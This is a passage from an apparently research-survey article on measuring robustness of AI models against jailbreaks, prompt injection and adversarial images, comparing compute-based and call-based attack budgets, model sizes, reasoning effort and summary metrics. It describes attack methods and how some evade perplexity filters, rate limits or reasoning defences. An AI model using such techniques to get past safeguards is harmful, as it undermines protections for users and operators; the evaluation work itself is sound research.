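An attack that needs less compute may also exist. Beyer and colleagues treat an attacker's compute as a budget to divide between improving the prompt and generating more answers from it. With the usual settings, gradient search generates only one answer at the end, which takes less than 0.01% of the compute. They reran five attacks on four open models and moved compute from search to sampling. At best, this reached the same success rate with a hundredth of the compute, or a success rate 37 percentage points higher with the same compute. It also changed which models looked safest.

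Ehghaghi and colleagues sampled one answer after every gradient step, which wastes less compute than the usual version. But in the token example above, the compute used for search in one step would be enough for nearly six more judged answers, or 52 more that the attacker reads personally. Their compute to 50% risk is therefore an upper limit on what a sensible attacker would use, just as robust accuracy under a weak attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

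Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, protected Llama 2 7B with filters that reject prompts that don't look like ordinary text, then adapted their strongest attack to get past each filter. One filter looks up how often pairs of tokens occur together in a large collection of text. The other scores the prompt with the language model itself, which takes the attacker much more compute because every candidate prompt has to go through the model.

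| Protection | Success rate | Median compute |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90% | 3.4 × 10^16 FLOPs |
| Token-pair filter | 62% | 5.2 × 10^16 FLOPs |
| Filter using the model | 62% | 23.4 × 10^16 FLOPs |

The attack needed about 4.5 times as much compute against the second filter as against the first, but the second filter blocked no more requests. Boreiko and colleagues say that this gives a "false sense of system robustness", because researchers with limited compute will give up and report that the defence works. By the work-factor standard, the second filter is better because the attacker needs more compute for the same result.

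The disagreement is mostly about how much the attack compute has to increase before it counts as protection. A factor of 4.5 is about two bits, which would stop a researcher on a tight budget but hardly a determined attacker, so Boreiko and colleagues have the better argument here. If a defence multiplied the compute by a million, Ehghaghi and colleagues would be right to call it protection. A report has to show both success rate and compute, because the filters look identical on success rate alone, while the second looks far stronger on compute alone.

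### The case for counting calls

He et al., who proposed the shared budget of target calls, wrote partly in reply to Ehghaghi et al. and Wang et al. He et al. first object that the compute behind commercial models is usually secret, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameter counts the formula needs. Ehghaghi et al. tested only open models and list closed ones as future work.

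The second objection is that a single compute total combines resources that are subject to different limits, which would be true even if the companies published everything. Operators limit calls to the target model, while the attacker's hardware or money limits calls to the attacker's own model. Gradients are available only to someone who has the target model's parameters, whatever their budget. Two attacks with equal FLOPs can therefore carry very different risks of the attacker getting caught.

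In one experiment, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran gradient search on a model with half a billion parameters and sent the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. Within ten steps, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests in the larger benchmark and 6% in the other. Nearly all the search ran on a model the attacker controls, so an operator would have seen at most ten prompts per request. A template attack with the same total compute could have sent many more.

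He et al. plot calls to the target on the main axis and calls to the attacker's model on a second one. They choose a success rate, find the smallest limit on target calls at which each attack reaches it, and compute the average number of attacker calls the attack used under that limit. Each attack becomes one point. An attack is worth considering only if no other attack needs fewer calls of one kind and no more of the other, and the attacks that meet this condition form the Pareto frontier.

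These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests, with target calls first and attacker calls second. Bold marks the attacks on the frontier.

| Attack | 30% success | 60% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting inside set scenarios | **1 and 17.5** | **1 and 17.5** | **4 and 30.3** |
| Tree search | **2 and 7.4** | **8 and 16.6** | 89 and 58.5 |
| Search for a varied set of prompts | 3 and 3.5 | **11 and 7.5** | **82 and 20.0** |
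| Step-by-step refinement | **3 and 2.3** | **13 and 7.1** | not reached |

Tree search is a reasonable compromise at a 30% success rate, but at 90% rewriting needs fewer calls of both kinds. The search for varied prompts is worse than refinement at 30% but is on the frontier at 60% and 90%. No attack needs the fewest calls of both kinds at any of the three success rates, so the choice depends on which kind of call the attacker is short of.

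A total in FLOPs settles that choice by fixing how many attacker calls a target call is worth, based on the sizes of the two models and the lengths of the texts. At 60% success, refinement needs 12 more target calls than rewriting and about ten fewer attacker calls. Rewriting therefore has the lower total if a target call is worth more than about 0.9 attacker calls, and refinement does otherwise. (The break-even point is somewhat higher in practice, because 13 calls is a limit and refinement often succeeds sooner.) For an attacker who could lose an account, a target call may be worth a hundred attacker calls, and the ranking by FLOPs would then be misleading.

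Counting calls leaves out text length, price and the work of writing templates by hand, which FLOPs don't measure either. The attacker calls in the plot also exclude the filter that rewriting uses to check its own prompts, so rewriting takes more computation than the plot suggests. Target calls are a poor measure for someone running an open model on their own machine, where no operator counts them.

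### Which axis to use

For an open model, compute is usually the better axis, because anyone who has downloaded the parameters can calculate gradients and make as many attempts as their hardware and time allow. Compute is also the fair unit for testing whether a complicated search beats simple sampling on the same model, provided that the judge's compute is counted for both methods or for neither.

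The operator of a closed service needs a curve over target calls, which shows how likely an attacker is to succeed before a rate limit or a suspension takes effect. The operator can change that limit directly. Attacker calls matter to the operator only as a sign of how many people have the resources to run the attack.

For one sampling attack on one model, plotting attack success against compute gives nearly the same curve as plotting it against the number of calls, so counting calls is enough. Comparing models of different sizes is harder because a larger model uses more compute at every step, whether or not it refuses more often.

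Neither unit converts directly into money or time. Ehghaghi and colleagues expect that a fixed factor for each kind of hardware will turn FLOPs into cost, but they also note that FLOPs leave out factors such as memory speed, delays and parallel processing. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that compares AI hardware on memory, communication between chips and FLOPs per second. Two attacks with equal FLOPs can take very different amounts of time, because gradient search can test its 128 candidates in parallel, whereas a refinement attack has to wait for each answer before writing the next prompt.

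An evaluator can let readers choose how to measure compute by recording the target's tokens, the attacker's tokens, the gradient steps and the judge's tokens separately for every attempt. Readers can add these up into FLOPs or count only the calls, but they can't recover the separate counts from a published total.

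## Comparing models of different sizes

Each attack step takes more compute on a larger model, so an evaluator testing whether size itself makes models more robust has to decide what counts as the same attack on small and large models.

### Why one attack setting cannot rank the models

An attack that sometimes breaks a large model may break a small one every time, and a weaker attack may break neither. Success rates near 0% or 100% don't show which model is more robust. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports an attack that reached 100% ASR against every model but needed more effort on some than others. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it took an average of 1.95 optimisation rounds on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55.61 on the 32-billion-parameter model.

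Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided saturation by varying the attack strength by task. They ran ten iterations of gradient search on three tasks and two iterations on three others. This keeps the differences between models visible within a task but makes success rates incomparable across tasks.

Small models may also fail a task before anyone attacks them. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model refused about 56% of requests without any attack, while the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98%. Howe and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only on requests that the model refused at first. This separates robustness from ability, but it means that each model is tested on a different set of requests. Those that a weak model still refuses are probably the most blatantly harmful,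 so the comparison may make the model look more robust than it is.

The effect of size is also easy to confuse with the effects of other differences between models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that ASR fell as models grew from 0.5 to 1 to 20 billion parameters. But the three models came from three developers, so the trend could equally reflect how each developer trained its model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models at one attack setting. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an ASR of 30.8%, an 8-billion-parameter one 18.4%, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 62.0%. Across all seven, the correlation between size and ASR was −0.64, too weak to rule out chance with so few models.

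Comparing models from one family removes some of this confusion, but the answer can still depend on the attack. The attack in *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025), which exploits a model's reasoning ability, worked better on the larger members of several families, by about 8 to 12 percentage points on average. For attacks in which a language model writes the prompts, the attacker's capability also matters. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models and found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A fixed attacker model is therefore a stronger test of small targets than of large ones, even if it makes the same number of attempts on each.

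### Three ways to match the attack

The simplest way to match attacks is to run the same number of steps on each model. An evaluator can also allow the same number of FLOPs, which gives the larger model fewer steps. Howe and colleagues instead divide the attack's compute by the compute that went into pretraining the target. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They estimate its compute as

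pretraining FLOPs ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of pretraining tokens

The factor of 6 is 2 for the forward pass plus 4 for the backward pass. An attack that processes T tokens, with each backward pass counted as two forward passes, takes about 2 × parameters × T. Dividing one by the other cancels the number of parameters:

share of pretraining compute ≈ T ÷ (3 × number of pretraining tokens)

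So at an equal share, the attacker gets more steps against a model that learned from more text, whatever its size.

In an invented example, a small model has 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion pretraining tokens, and a large one has 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Each attack step processes 10,000 tokens. Against the small model, the attack succeeds on 50% of requests within 100 steps. Against the large one, it succeeds on 20% within 10 steps, 50% within 100 and 75% within 500.

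| Attacks matched by | Steps on small model | Steps on large model | ASR, small | ASR, large | More robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| FLOPs | 100 | 10 | 50% | 20% | Large |
| Share of pretraining compute | 100 | 500 | 50% | 75% | Small |

An attack step on the large model takes ten times as much compute as one on the small model, so an attack with the same FLOPs can run only a tenth as many steps. The large model was also trained on five times as many tokens, so if the attack budget is instead the same fraction of each model's training compute, the attack can run five times as many steps on the large model as on the small one.

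Each row is useful for a different question. Comparing models at equal FLOPs suits attacks on open models, and comparing them at equal steps shows whether the search itself gets harder as models grow. Attackers don't care what share of the pretraining compute an attack takes, but that share helps show whether robustness keeps pace with the compute developers put into bigger models.

### Results for Pythia and Qwen2.5

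Howe and colleagues attacked ten models from the Pythia family, from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam or which of two words is longer. It is clear whether an attack on these tasks has succeeded, and even very small models can do most of them. Without an attack, the 7.6-million-parameter model classified 98% of the spam test correctly.

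All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so an equal share of pretraining compute means an equal number of attack steps. Howe and colleagues used this to correct a bug that had undercounted the compute for their largest model. For Qwen2.5, they had to guess the token counts from partly published figures, settling on 18 trillion for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 10.5 trillion for the larger ones. At an equal share, the smallest model faces about 1.7 times as many steps as the others, and the size of that disadvantage depends on the guess.

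#### The logit scale

They plotted attack success on a logit scale, which replaces each ASR with the logarithm of its odds:

logit(ASR) = log₁₀(ASR ÷ (1 − ASR))

On a base-10 logit scale, an attack success rate of 50% becomes 0, 9.1% becomes −1 and 90.9% becomes 1. This spreads out rates near 0% and 100%. On an ordinary axis, 0.1% and 1% are almost the same height, although the attacker may need ten times as much compute to get from one to the other. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% can't be plotted on the logit scale because their logits are infinite.

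With compute κ on a logarithmic axis, the measured curves came out close to straight lines:

logit(ASR) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b

The odds of success therefore grow in proportion to κ^a. If a = 1 and the ASR starts at 1%, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by ten, and the ASR rises to 9.2%, 50%, 91% and then 99%. Repeated sampling gives the same figures when the chance of success per attempt follows a Beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 99. If a = 0.5, the attacker needs a hundredfold increase in compute to multiply the odds by ten.

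The slope a is useful for comparing models of different sizes because it doesn't depend on the unit of compute. Changing the unit from steps to FLOPs, or to a share of pretraining compute, multiplies each model's compute figures by a constant specific to that model, which only shifts its line sideways on a logarithmic axis. The unit can therefore change which of two models looks more robust at a given point, but not which has the steeper slope.

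#### An uneven effect of size

Adam Gleave, one of the paper's co-authors, pointed out in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that the lines for larger models tend to start lower and rise less steeply. Both tendencies favour the larger model, but neither holds in every case. Under gradient search on Pythia, the slope generally fell with size on the four natural-text tasks, such as spam detection and film reviews. Size barely affected the slope on two artificial tasks, comparing passwords and word lengths. Under a gradient-free search, larger Pythia models had steeper slopes on the spam task.

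Results at a single attack strength were just as uneven. On film reviews, ten iterations of gradient search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 123.7 million. For Qwen2.5, larger models seemed more robust on two of the four classification tasks that Howe and colleagues tried.

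That spam result shows how much the choice of matching matters for real models. The larger model was easier to break at equal steps, and so also at an equal share of pretraining compute. But Howe and colleagues report that larger models in both families always took more compute to attack when measured in total FLOPs. A developer could therefore truthfully describe the larger spam filter as weaker or as harder to attack, depending on the measure.

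None of these classifiers had any safety training. When Howe and colleagues tested safety-trained Qwen2.5 models on StrongREJECT, robustness rose steadily with size. They think larger models learn more from each safety example, and their adversarial training experiments support this. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given robustness but more FLOPs, so comparisons of the defender's effort also depend on the unit used.

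On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the target's pretraining compute per email succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time. The developer does this training once, and it takes as much compute as attacking ten emails. Even so, for every model size in the study, attackers gained when both sides doubled their compute.

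### What a 20-fold rise in compute contains

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared sizes, using three Qwen2.5 models already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The table shows the compute, in TFLOPs, needed to reach 50% risk on their larger benchmark, with the ASR after ten steps in brackets.

| Parameters | Gradient search | Refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
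| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute for gradient search rises 20-fold, while the compute for templates rises 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger size protects a model strongly against gradient search but hardly at all against templates.

Most of the 20-fold rise comes from the extra compute needed to run a bigger model. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so an attack with the same number of steps would take up to 15 times as much compute. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 for the larger model's extra resistance. The true factor is somewhat higher, because the judge uses the same compute for every target. The total compute per step therefore grows by less than 15 times.

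The judge matters less for the two larger models, where the search accounts for most of the total compute. Reaching 50% risk takes 2.3 times as much compute for the 7-billion-parameter model as for the 3-billion-parameter one, which is about the ratio of their sizes. By this measure, the larger model is harder to attack only because it takes more compute to run. The fall in ten-step ASR from 81% to 73% is better evidence that it is more resistant.

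The smallest model is also a poor baseline for the ratio because it refused only about 56% of StrongREJECT requests without an attack. If it refuses a similar share of the requests that Ehghaghi and colleagues used, risk is already close to 50% before the attack starts, and 20.0 TFLOPs is little more than the compute for one step.

The 2.8-fold rise for templates has the opposite flaw. Most of a template attack's compute goes to the judge, and against the smallest target nearly all of it does. The judge's compute doesn't grow with the size of the target. Without the judge, the rise would be about 15-fold or more, similar to the rise for gradient search.

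The conclusion that templates work about as well on larger models still holds, but the success rates support it better than the compute does. After ten steps, the template attack's success rate fell only from 99% to 94% as the models grew, while gradient search's fell from 99% to 73%. On the second benchmark, Ehghaghi and colleagues found compute ratios of 19.8 and 2.7. This shows that the measurements are repeatable, but it can't correct for the judge, because they counted its compute the same way on both benchmarks.

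Attack compute can also be measured as a share of the target model's pretraining compute. Using the token counts that Howe and colleagues estimated, the largest of the three models took about nine times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. From the smallest model to the largest, the share needed to reach 50% risk therefore roughly doubles for gradient search but falls to about a third for templates, so by this measure the template attack gets easier as the model grows.

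### The defender's compute as a second axis

A defender can use more compute by running a larger model or by having the model reason for longer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can ask for more or less of this without changing the model. An evaluation can therefore vary both the attacker's effort and the amount of reasoning, and show the ASR for each combination in a grid. Each row is then an ordinary effort curve at a fixed amount of reasoning, and a point estimate is a single cell.

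Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) drew these grids for two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Depending on the attack, they measured the attacker's resources by prompt length, number of queries, optimisation steps, or number of instructions planted in a web page. In many tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring planted text that told it to give a wrong answer.

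The ASR rose with attacker resources and fell with more reasoning. For most tasks with a clear right answer, the ASR at any fixed level of attacker resources fell towards zero as reasoning increased. Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for these tasks, which makes the result more impressive than a similar one from a defence built against a known attack.

The grids also show that reasoning didn't help when the attacker could rephrase harmful requests freely. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a rephrased request may no longer break the model's rules even though the grader still counts the answer as harmful. Their examples support that, but developers also face ambiguous requests in practice, so the arithmetic results are probably at the optimistic end of the range.

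In some grids, the attack success rate first rose and then fell as the model reasoned more. Zaremba and colleagues think this happened because a model that reasoned very little couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction, such as multiplying the correct answer by seven. An evaluator who compared only the two lowest levels of reasoning would have concluded that reasoning makes the model less safe.

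The defender doesn't fully control this axis. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that persuades the model to reason less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. They also found that, at all but the lowest setting, the answers with the most reasoning had a higher ASR than typical answers, apparently because the model was stuck in unproductive loops. A plot should therefore show both the reasoning level the operator requested and how much reasoning the model did.

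They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at the next three, and 22.6 at the highest. With only 20 successful prompts per level, the difference between the lowest and highest levels is convincing, but the order of the middle three is not.

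Reasoning effort has a large effect on some newer models and a small effect on others. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on harmful requests whose purpose the model had to piece together from a long text. It responded safely 7% of the time at low reasoning effort, 60% at medium and 76% at high. Most failures at low effort came from not noticing the harm, a kind of mistake that more thinking can fix.

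In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a trained attacker model planted instructions for GPT-5.6 Terra to follow. Raising Terra's reasoning effort from low to high lowered the attacker's ASR only from 19.4% to 17.6% after one attempt and from 48.4% to 43.6% after ten. Nine more attempts raised ASR far more than the extra reasoning lowered it.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra reasoning consistently lowered robustness when the attacker could read the intermediate steps. A grid measured with hidden reasoning therefore doesn't apply to a service that shows its reasoning.

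### Attack steps at several budgets and levels of defence

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, also varied the perturbation budget. They attacked models that take both images and text, using PGD to alter an image until the model described an object with a wrong word chosen by the attacker. The prompt instructed the model to trust a written description if it conflicted with the image. The defender's effort, K, is the number of times the prompt repeated that description, with K = 0 meaning no such instruction. This adds a few dozen input tokens and no reasoning, so this defence takes much less compute than the one Zaremba and colleagues studied.

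The table shows the number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, averaged over four images and three questions about each. The three models have similar designs but different amounts of adversarial training.

| Adversarial training | Budget ε | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Light | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
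| Light | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 16/255 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Heavy | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

At 64/255, the repeated description multiplied the number of steps by 2.5 for the heavily trained model, 1.4 for the lightly trained one and 1.2 for the untrained one. McDonald and colleagues infer that extra compute at the time of use helps most when the model is already fairly robust, because only then can it still follow instructions about an altered image.

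They also argue that a smaller budget lets less robust models benefit. The lightly trained model gained 8.4 steps at 16/255 and 2.5 steps at 64/255, but as a ratio the gains were almost the same, 1.45 and 1.37, and the standard errors at 16/255 are about 7 steps. The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence that adversarial training matters.

Greater size didn't make up for a lack of heavy adversarial training when McDonald and colleagues tested models on 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool image-reading AI systems. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 27.0% to 27.5% for a Llama model with 90 billion parameters, and from 13.0% to 18.0% for a Qwen model with 72 billion. It raised accuracy from 62% to 73% for a much smaller model with heavy adversarial training. The accuracy levels aren't comparable because the large models had to choose from 1,000 labels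 and the smaller one from only 30. But the longer list is unlikely to explain why the Qwen model gained only 5 points on altered images, since reasoning helped it by about 10 points on unaltered ones.

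## Summary statistics for a whole curve

Some decisions require one number per model, such as ranking entries on a leaderboard or choosing among fifty trained versions of a classifier. Scionis and colleagues measured 30 defences under four norms, which produced 120 curves, too many to rank by eye.

If one model's curve lies above another's at every budget, most summary statistics rank the higher curve first. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight the statistic gives to small budgets relative to large ones, and every statistic below includes such a weighting.

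### Mean and median distance

When the attacker may make changes of any size, Carlini and colleagues consider the mean or median distance to an adversarial example the most useful single number. Success rate is uninformative in that case because every attack should eventually succeed. As an alternative, they suggest stating a limit and counting any larger perturbation as a failed attack, which again gives a point estimate.

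The mean distance equals the whole area under the robustness curve, because each image counts towards robust accuracy only up to its own distance. For n images with distances d₁ to dₙ,

∫ ρ(ε) dε = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

In the ten-image example, in units of 1/255, model A keeps 90% accuracy up to a budget of 7, 80% from 7 to 8, 60% from 8 to 9, 30% from 9 to 10 and 10% from 10 to 11. The area under its accuracy curve is 6.3 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 8.1, which is also the average of A's ten distances. For model B, the area and the average distance are both 9.8.

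The mean is sensitive to the few most resistant images. If the attack needed a distance of 40/255 instead of 20/255 to succeed on B's most resistant image, B's mean would rise from 9.8/255 to 11.8/255 with the other nine images unchanged. If the attack never succeeds on an image, that image has no distance, and the mean is undefined until the evaluator chooses a cap.

The median has neither problem, because it depends only on the budget at which half the images fail. It is 9 for A and 10.5 for B. But a model with distances 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 20, 20, 20 and 20 also has a median of 9. That model gets 40% of the images wrong with no attack and withstands nearly 20/255 on another 40%, so it has little in common with A. The median is also zero for every model with clean accuracy below 50%, however different their curves are. Cinà and colleagues add that a median doesn't show whether the attack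 keeps succeeding at larger budgets, which evaluators need to know to spot a broken attack.

Carlini and colleagues note that papers also differ on whether to include images that the model misclassifies without an attack. Leaving them out removes one zero from A's values and two from B's. A's mean rises from 8.1 to 9.0 and B's from 9.8 to 12.25, which nearly doubles B's lead.

### Areas that stop at a chosen budget

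An evaluator who doesn't care about very large perturbations can compute the area under the curve only up to a chosen limit. For the two example models, which one ranks higher depends on that limit.

| Upper limit | Area for model A | Area for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| 12/255 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 16/255 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 20/255 | 8.1 | 9.8 |

A has the larger area under the curve for any upper limit below 12.75/255, and B has the larger area for any limit above it. B is the more accurate model from 9/255 onwards and leads by 40% to 0% at 12/255, but A still has the larger area up to 12/255 because of its lead at smaller budgets.

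Researchers have proposed areas both with and without a limit. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses an area up to a chosen maximum budget. Its argument is that real attackers can use many sizes of perturbation, and that people may still recognise an image after a visible change. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) avoids the limit with the Accuracy-Robustness Area (ARA), the area between the model's curve and the flat line of a naive classifier that ignores the image. For a curve that falls in a straight line,

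ARA ≈ ½ × S × (A − N)

where A is clean accuracy, N is the naive classifier's accuracy and S is the budget at which the model does no better than the naive one. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 models has 68.4% clean accuracy and an S of about 0.07. The formula gives 0.0204, and the measured area is 0.0197.

Very different models can have the same ARA. On a ten-class task, a model with 90% clean accuracy that falls to chance at a budget of 0.05 can have an ARA of 0.02, and so can a model with 50% clean accuracy that falls to chance at 0.10.

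*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) objects to both kinds of statistic. The ARA covers the entire curve regardless of the model's intended use, while a metric that needs a maximum perturbation lets evaluators choose that maximum, so results vary between experiments. The second objection is easier to answer, because an evaluator can fix the limit before testing, at the budget where people start to label the perturbed inputs differently. The ranking still depends on this choice, but readers can see and dispute it.

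The area also depends on how many budgets are measured. With a minimum-norm attack, the area is exact for the distances found, but evaluators who test only a few budgets usually join the points with straight lines. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that learn to predict and control simulated environments, calculates its normalised area this way. If an evaluator tested the example models only at 0 and 8/255, A's area up to 8/255 would be 6.0 instead of 7.1, and B's would be 5.6 instead of 5.7. A's lead would shrink from 1.4 to 0.4 because its curve stays high before dropping, so the straight line runs well below it.

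*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) uses the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. Its "adversarial hypervolume" averages normalised confidence scores on the worst-case examples over a range of perturbation sizes. This separates images that the model only just gets right from those it gets right with high confidence. But confidence can change while every label stays the same, for instance if a developer rescales the model's outputs, so a higher score need not mean that the attacker fails more often.

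### Dividing by the starting accuracy

A model that starts with higher clean accuracy tends to have a larger area, even if it loses accuracy faster. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, ran into this when they compared models trained on MNIST digits, which reach about 99% accuracy, with models trained on CIFAR-10, which peaked at around 80% in their set-up. They divided the area by the starting accuracy:

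R = ∫ ρ(ε) dε ÷ (ρ(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀)), from ε₀ to ε₁

R is 1 if accuracy never falls over the interval and close to 0 if accuracy drops to near zero immediately. When the interval starts at zero and covers the whole curve, R is the mean distance of the correctly labelled images divided by the length of the interval. Over 0 to 20/255, R is 0.45 for model A and 0.61 for model B.

The division makes low clean accuracy an advantage, as shown by three CIFAR-10 models that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at increasing budgets. The last two columns below come from linearly interpolating their published accuracies between 0 and 16/255.

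| Training budget | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average accuracy over the range | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 53% | 0.61 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 55% | 0.73 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 28% | 0.86 |

The third model has the best R, although the second is more accurate at all three budgets. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" would have a perfect R of 1.

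This follows from the stated aim of Kunhardt and colleagues, which is to measure how far performance moves from where it started, not how much it differs overall. R is reasonable for studying whether one kind of image makes models lose accuracy faster than another, but it is a bad way to choose a model.

They also warn that R is misleading for comparing datasets with different numbers of classes, since guessing gives 50% accuracy with two classes and 10% with ten. They call the interval an experimental choice and used 0 to 0.3 for both datasets, though perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 is already impossible from 0.106. Some of their CIFAR-10 curves rose again at large budgets, which they attribute to saturated images and near-chance performance. A true robustness curve can't rise, so the rebound also suggests that their one-step attack was too weak at those budgets.

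### The average certified radius

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image to certify a distance. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of this distance over the test set, with misclassified images counted as 0. *MACER* (2020), which introduced a training method that enlarges the certified distance, notes that the ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

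For one correctly labelled image, the certified radius under the ℓ2 norm is

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that the underlying model labels correctly, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If p is below 0.5, the radius is 0.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using the ACR, mainly because Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep as p approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image lengthens its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image adds the same amount. A training method can therefore increase the ACR by raising p on images that the model already handles almost perfectly.

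The ACR also depends on how many noisy copies the evaluator uses. Nobody can measure p exactly, so the method takes a cautious lower estimate from N copies, which gets closer to p as N grows. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, and the other labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, same answer every time | ACR, 90% right on every image |
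|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice. Beyond 200 copies, the useless classifier stays ahead because its answers never vary and its radius on half the images grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

On real models the effect is a trade-off between small and large radii, as in these results for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. Plain training adds random noise to the images. CAT-RS had the highest ACR of the published methods. Sun and colleagues designed the third method to exploit ACR, and among other changes, it stops training on hard images.

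| Training method | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The constant classifier is an artificial case, since anyone who looked at its accuracy at radius 0 would reject it. The more practical worry is that a method can raise its ACR while losing accuracy at small radii. CAT-RS is almost three times as accurate as plain training at a radius of 1.5 but loses six points at radius 0. Some users would accept that trade, but the ACR shows only a gain. Sun and colleagues agree that the field has advanced, but seven of the 13 papers from leading conferences in their survey claimed the best result on the ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

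They recommend reporting the curve. When N is the same for all models, this means giving the best certified accuracy at several radii. When N varies, it means giving the full distribution of p, because a model with higher p across that distribution will usually have larger radii whatever N the evaluator chooses.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues proposed their index as a way to rank defences without choosing a reference budget. They begin with the defence frontier, the counterpart of the attack frontier. For each image, they take the largest minimal distance that any model in the pool achieves:

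d_frontier(x) = max over all models f of d(x; f)

The frontier's curve describes an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides a model's area by the frontier's:

DOI(f) = AUREC(f) ÷ AUREC(frontier)

Both areas are measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. If the two lists in the ten-image example give the images in the same order, the frontier's distances are 0, 7, 8, 8, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and its area is 11.2. Model A's DOI is then 8.1 ÷ 11.2, or 72%, and model B's is 88%.

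No model's distance on any image exceeds the end of the frontier, so the area under each model's curve equals its full mean distance. The DOI divides all these areas by the same number, so it ranks the models in a pool exactly as the mean distance does and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

The index can rank models differently from a conventional leaderboard. These results use ℓ∞ attacks with 12,000 queries per image and reference budgets of 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 models (labelled C) and 4/255 for the ImageNet models (labelled I).

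| Model | Accuracy at the reference budget | DOI |
|---|---|---|
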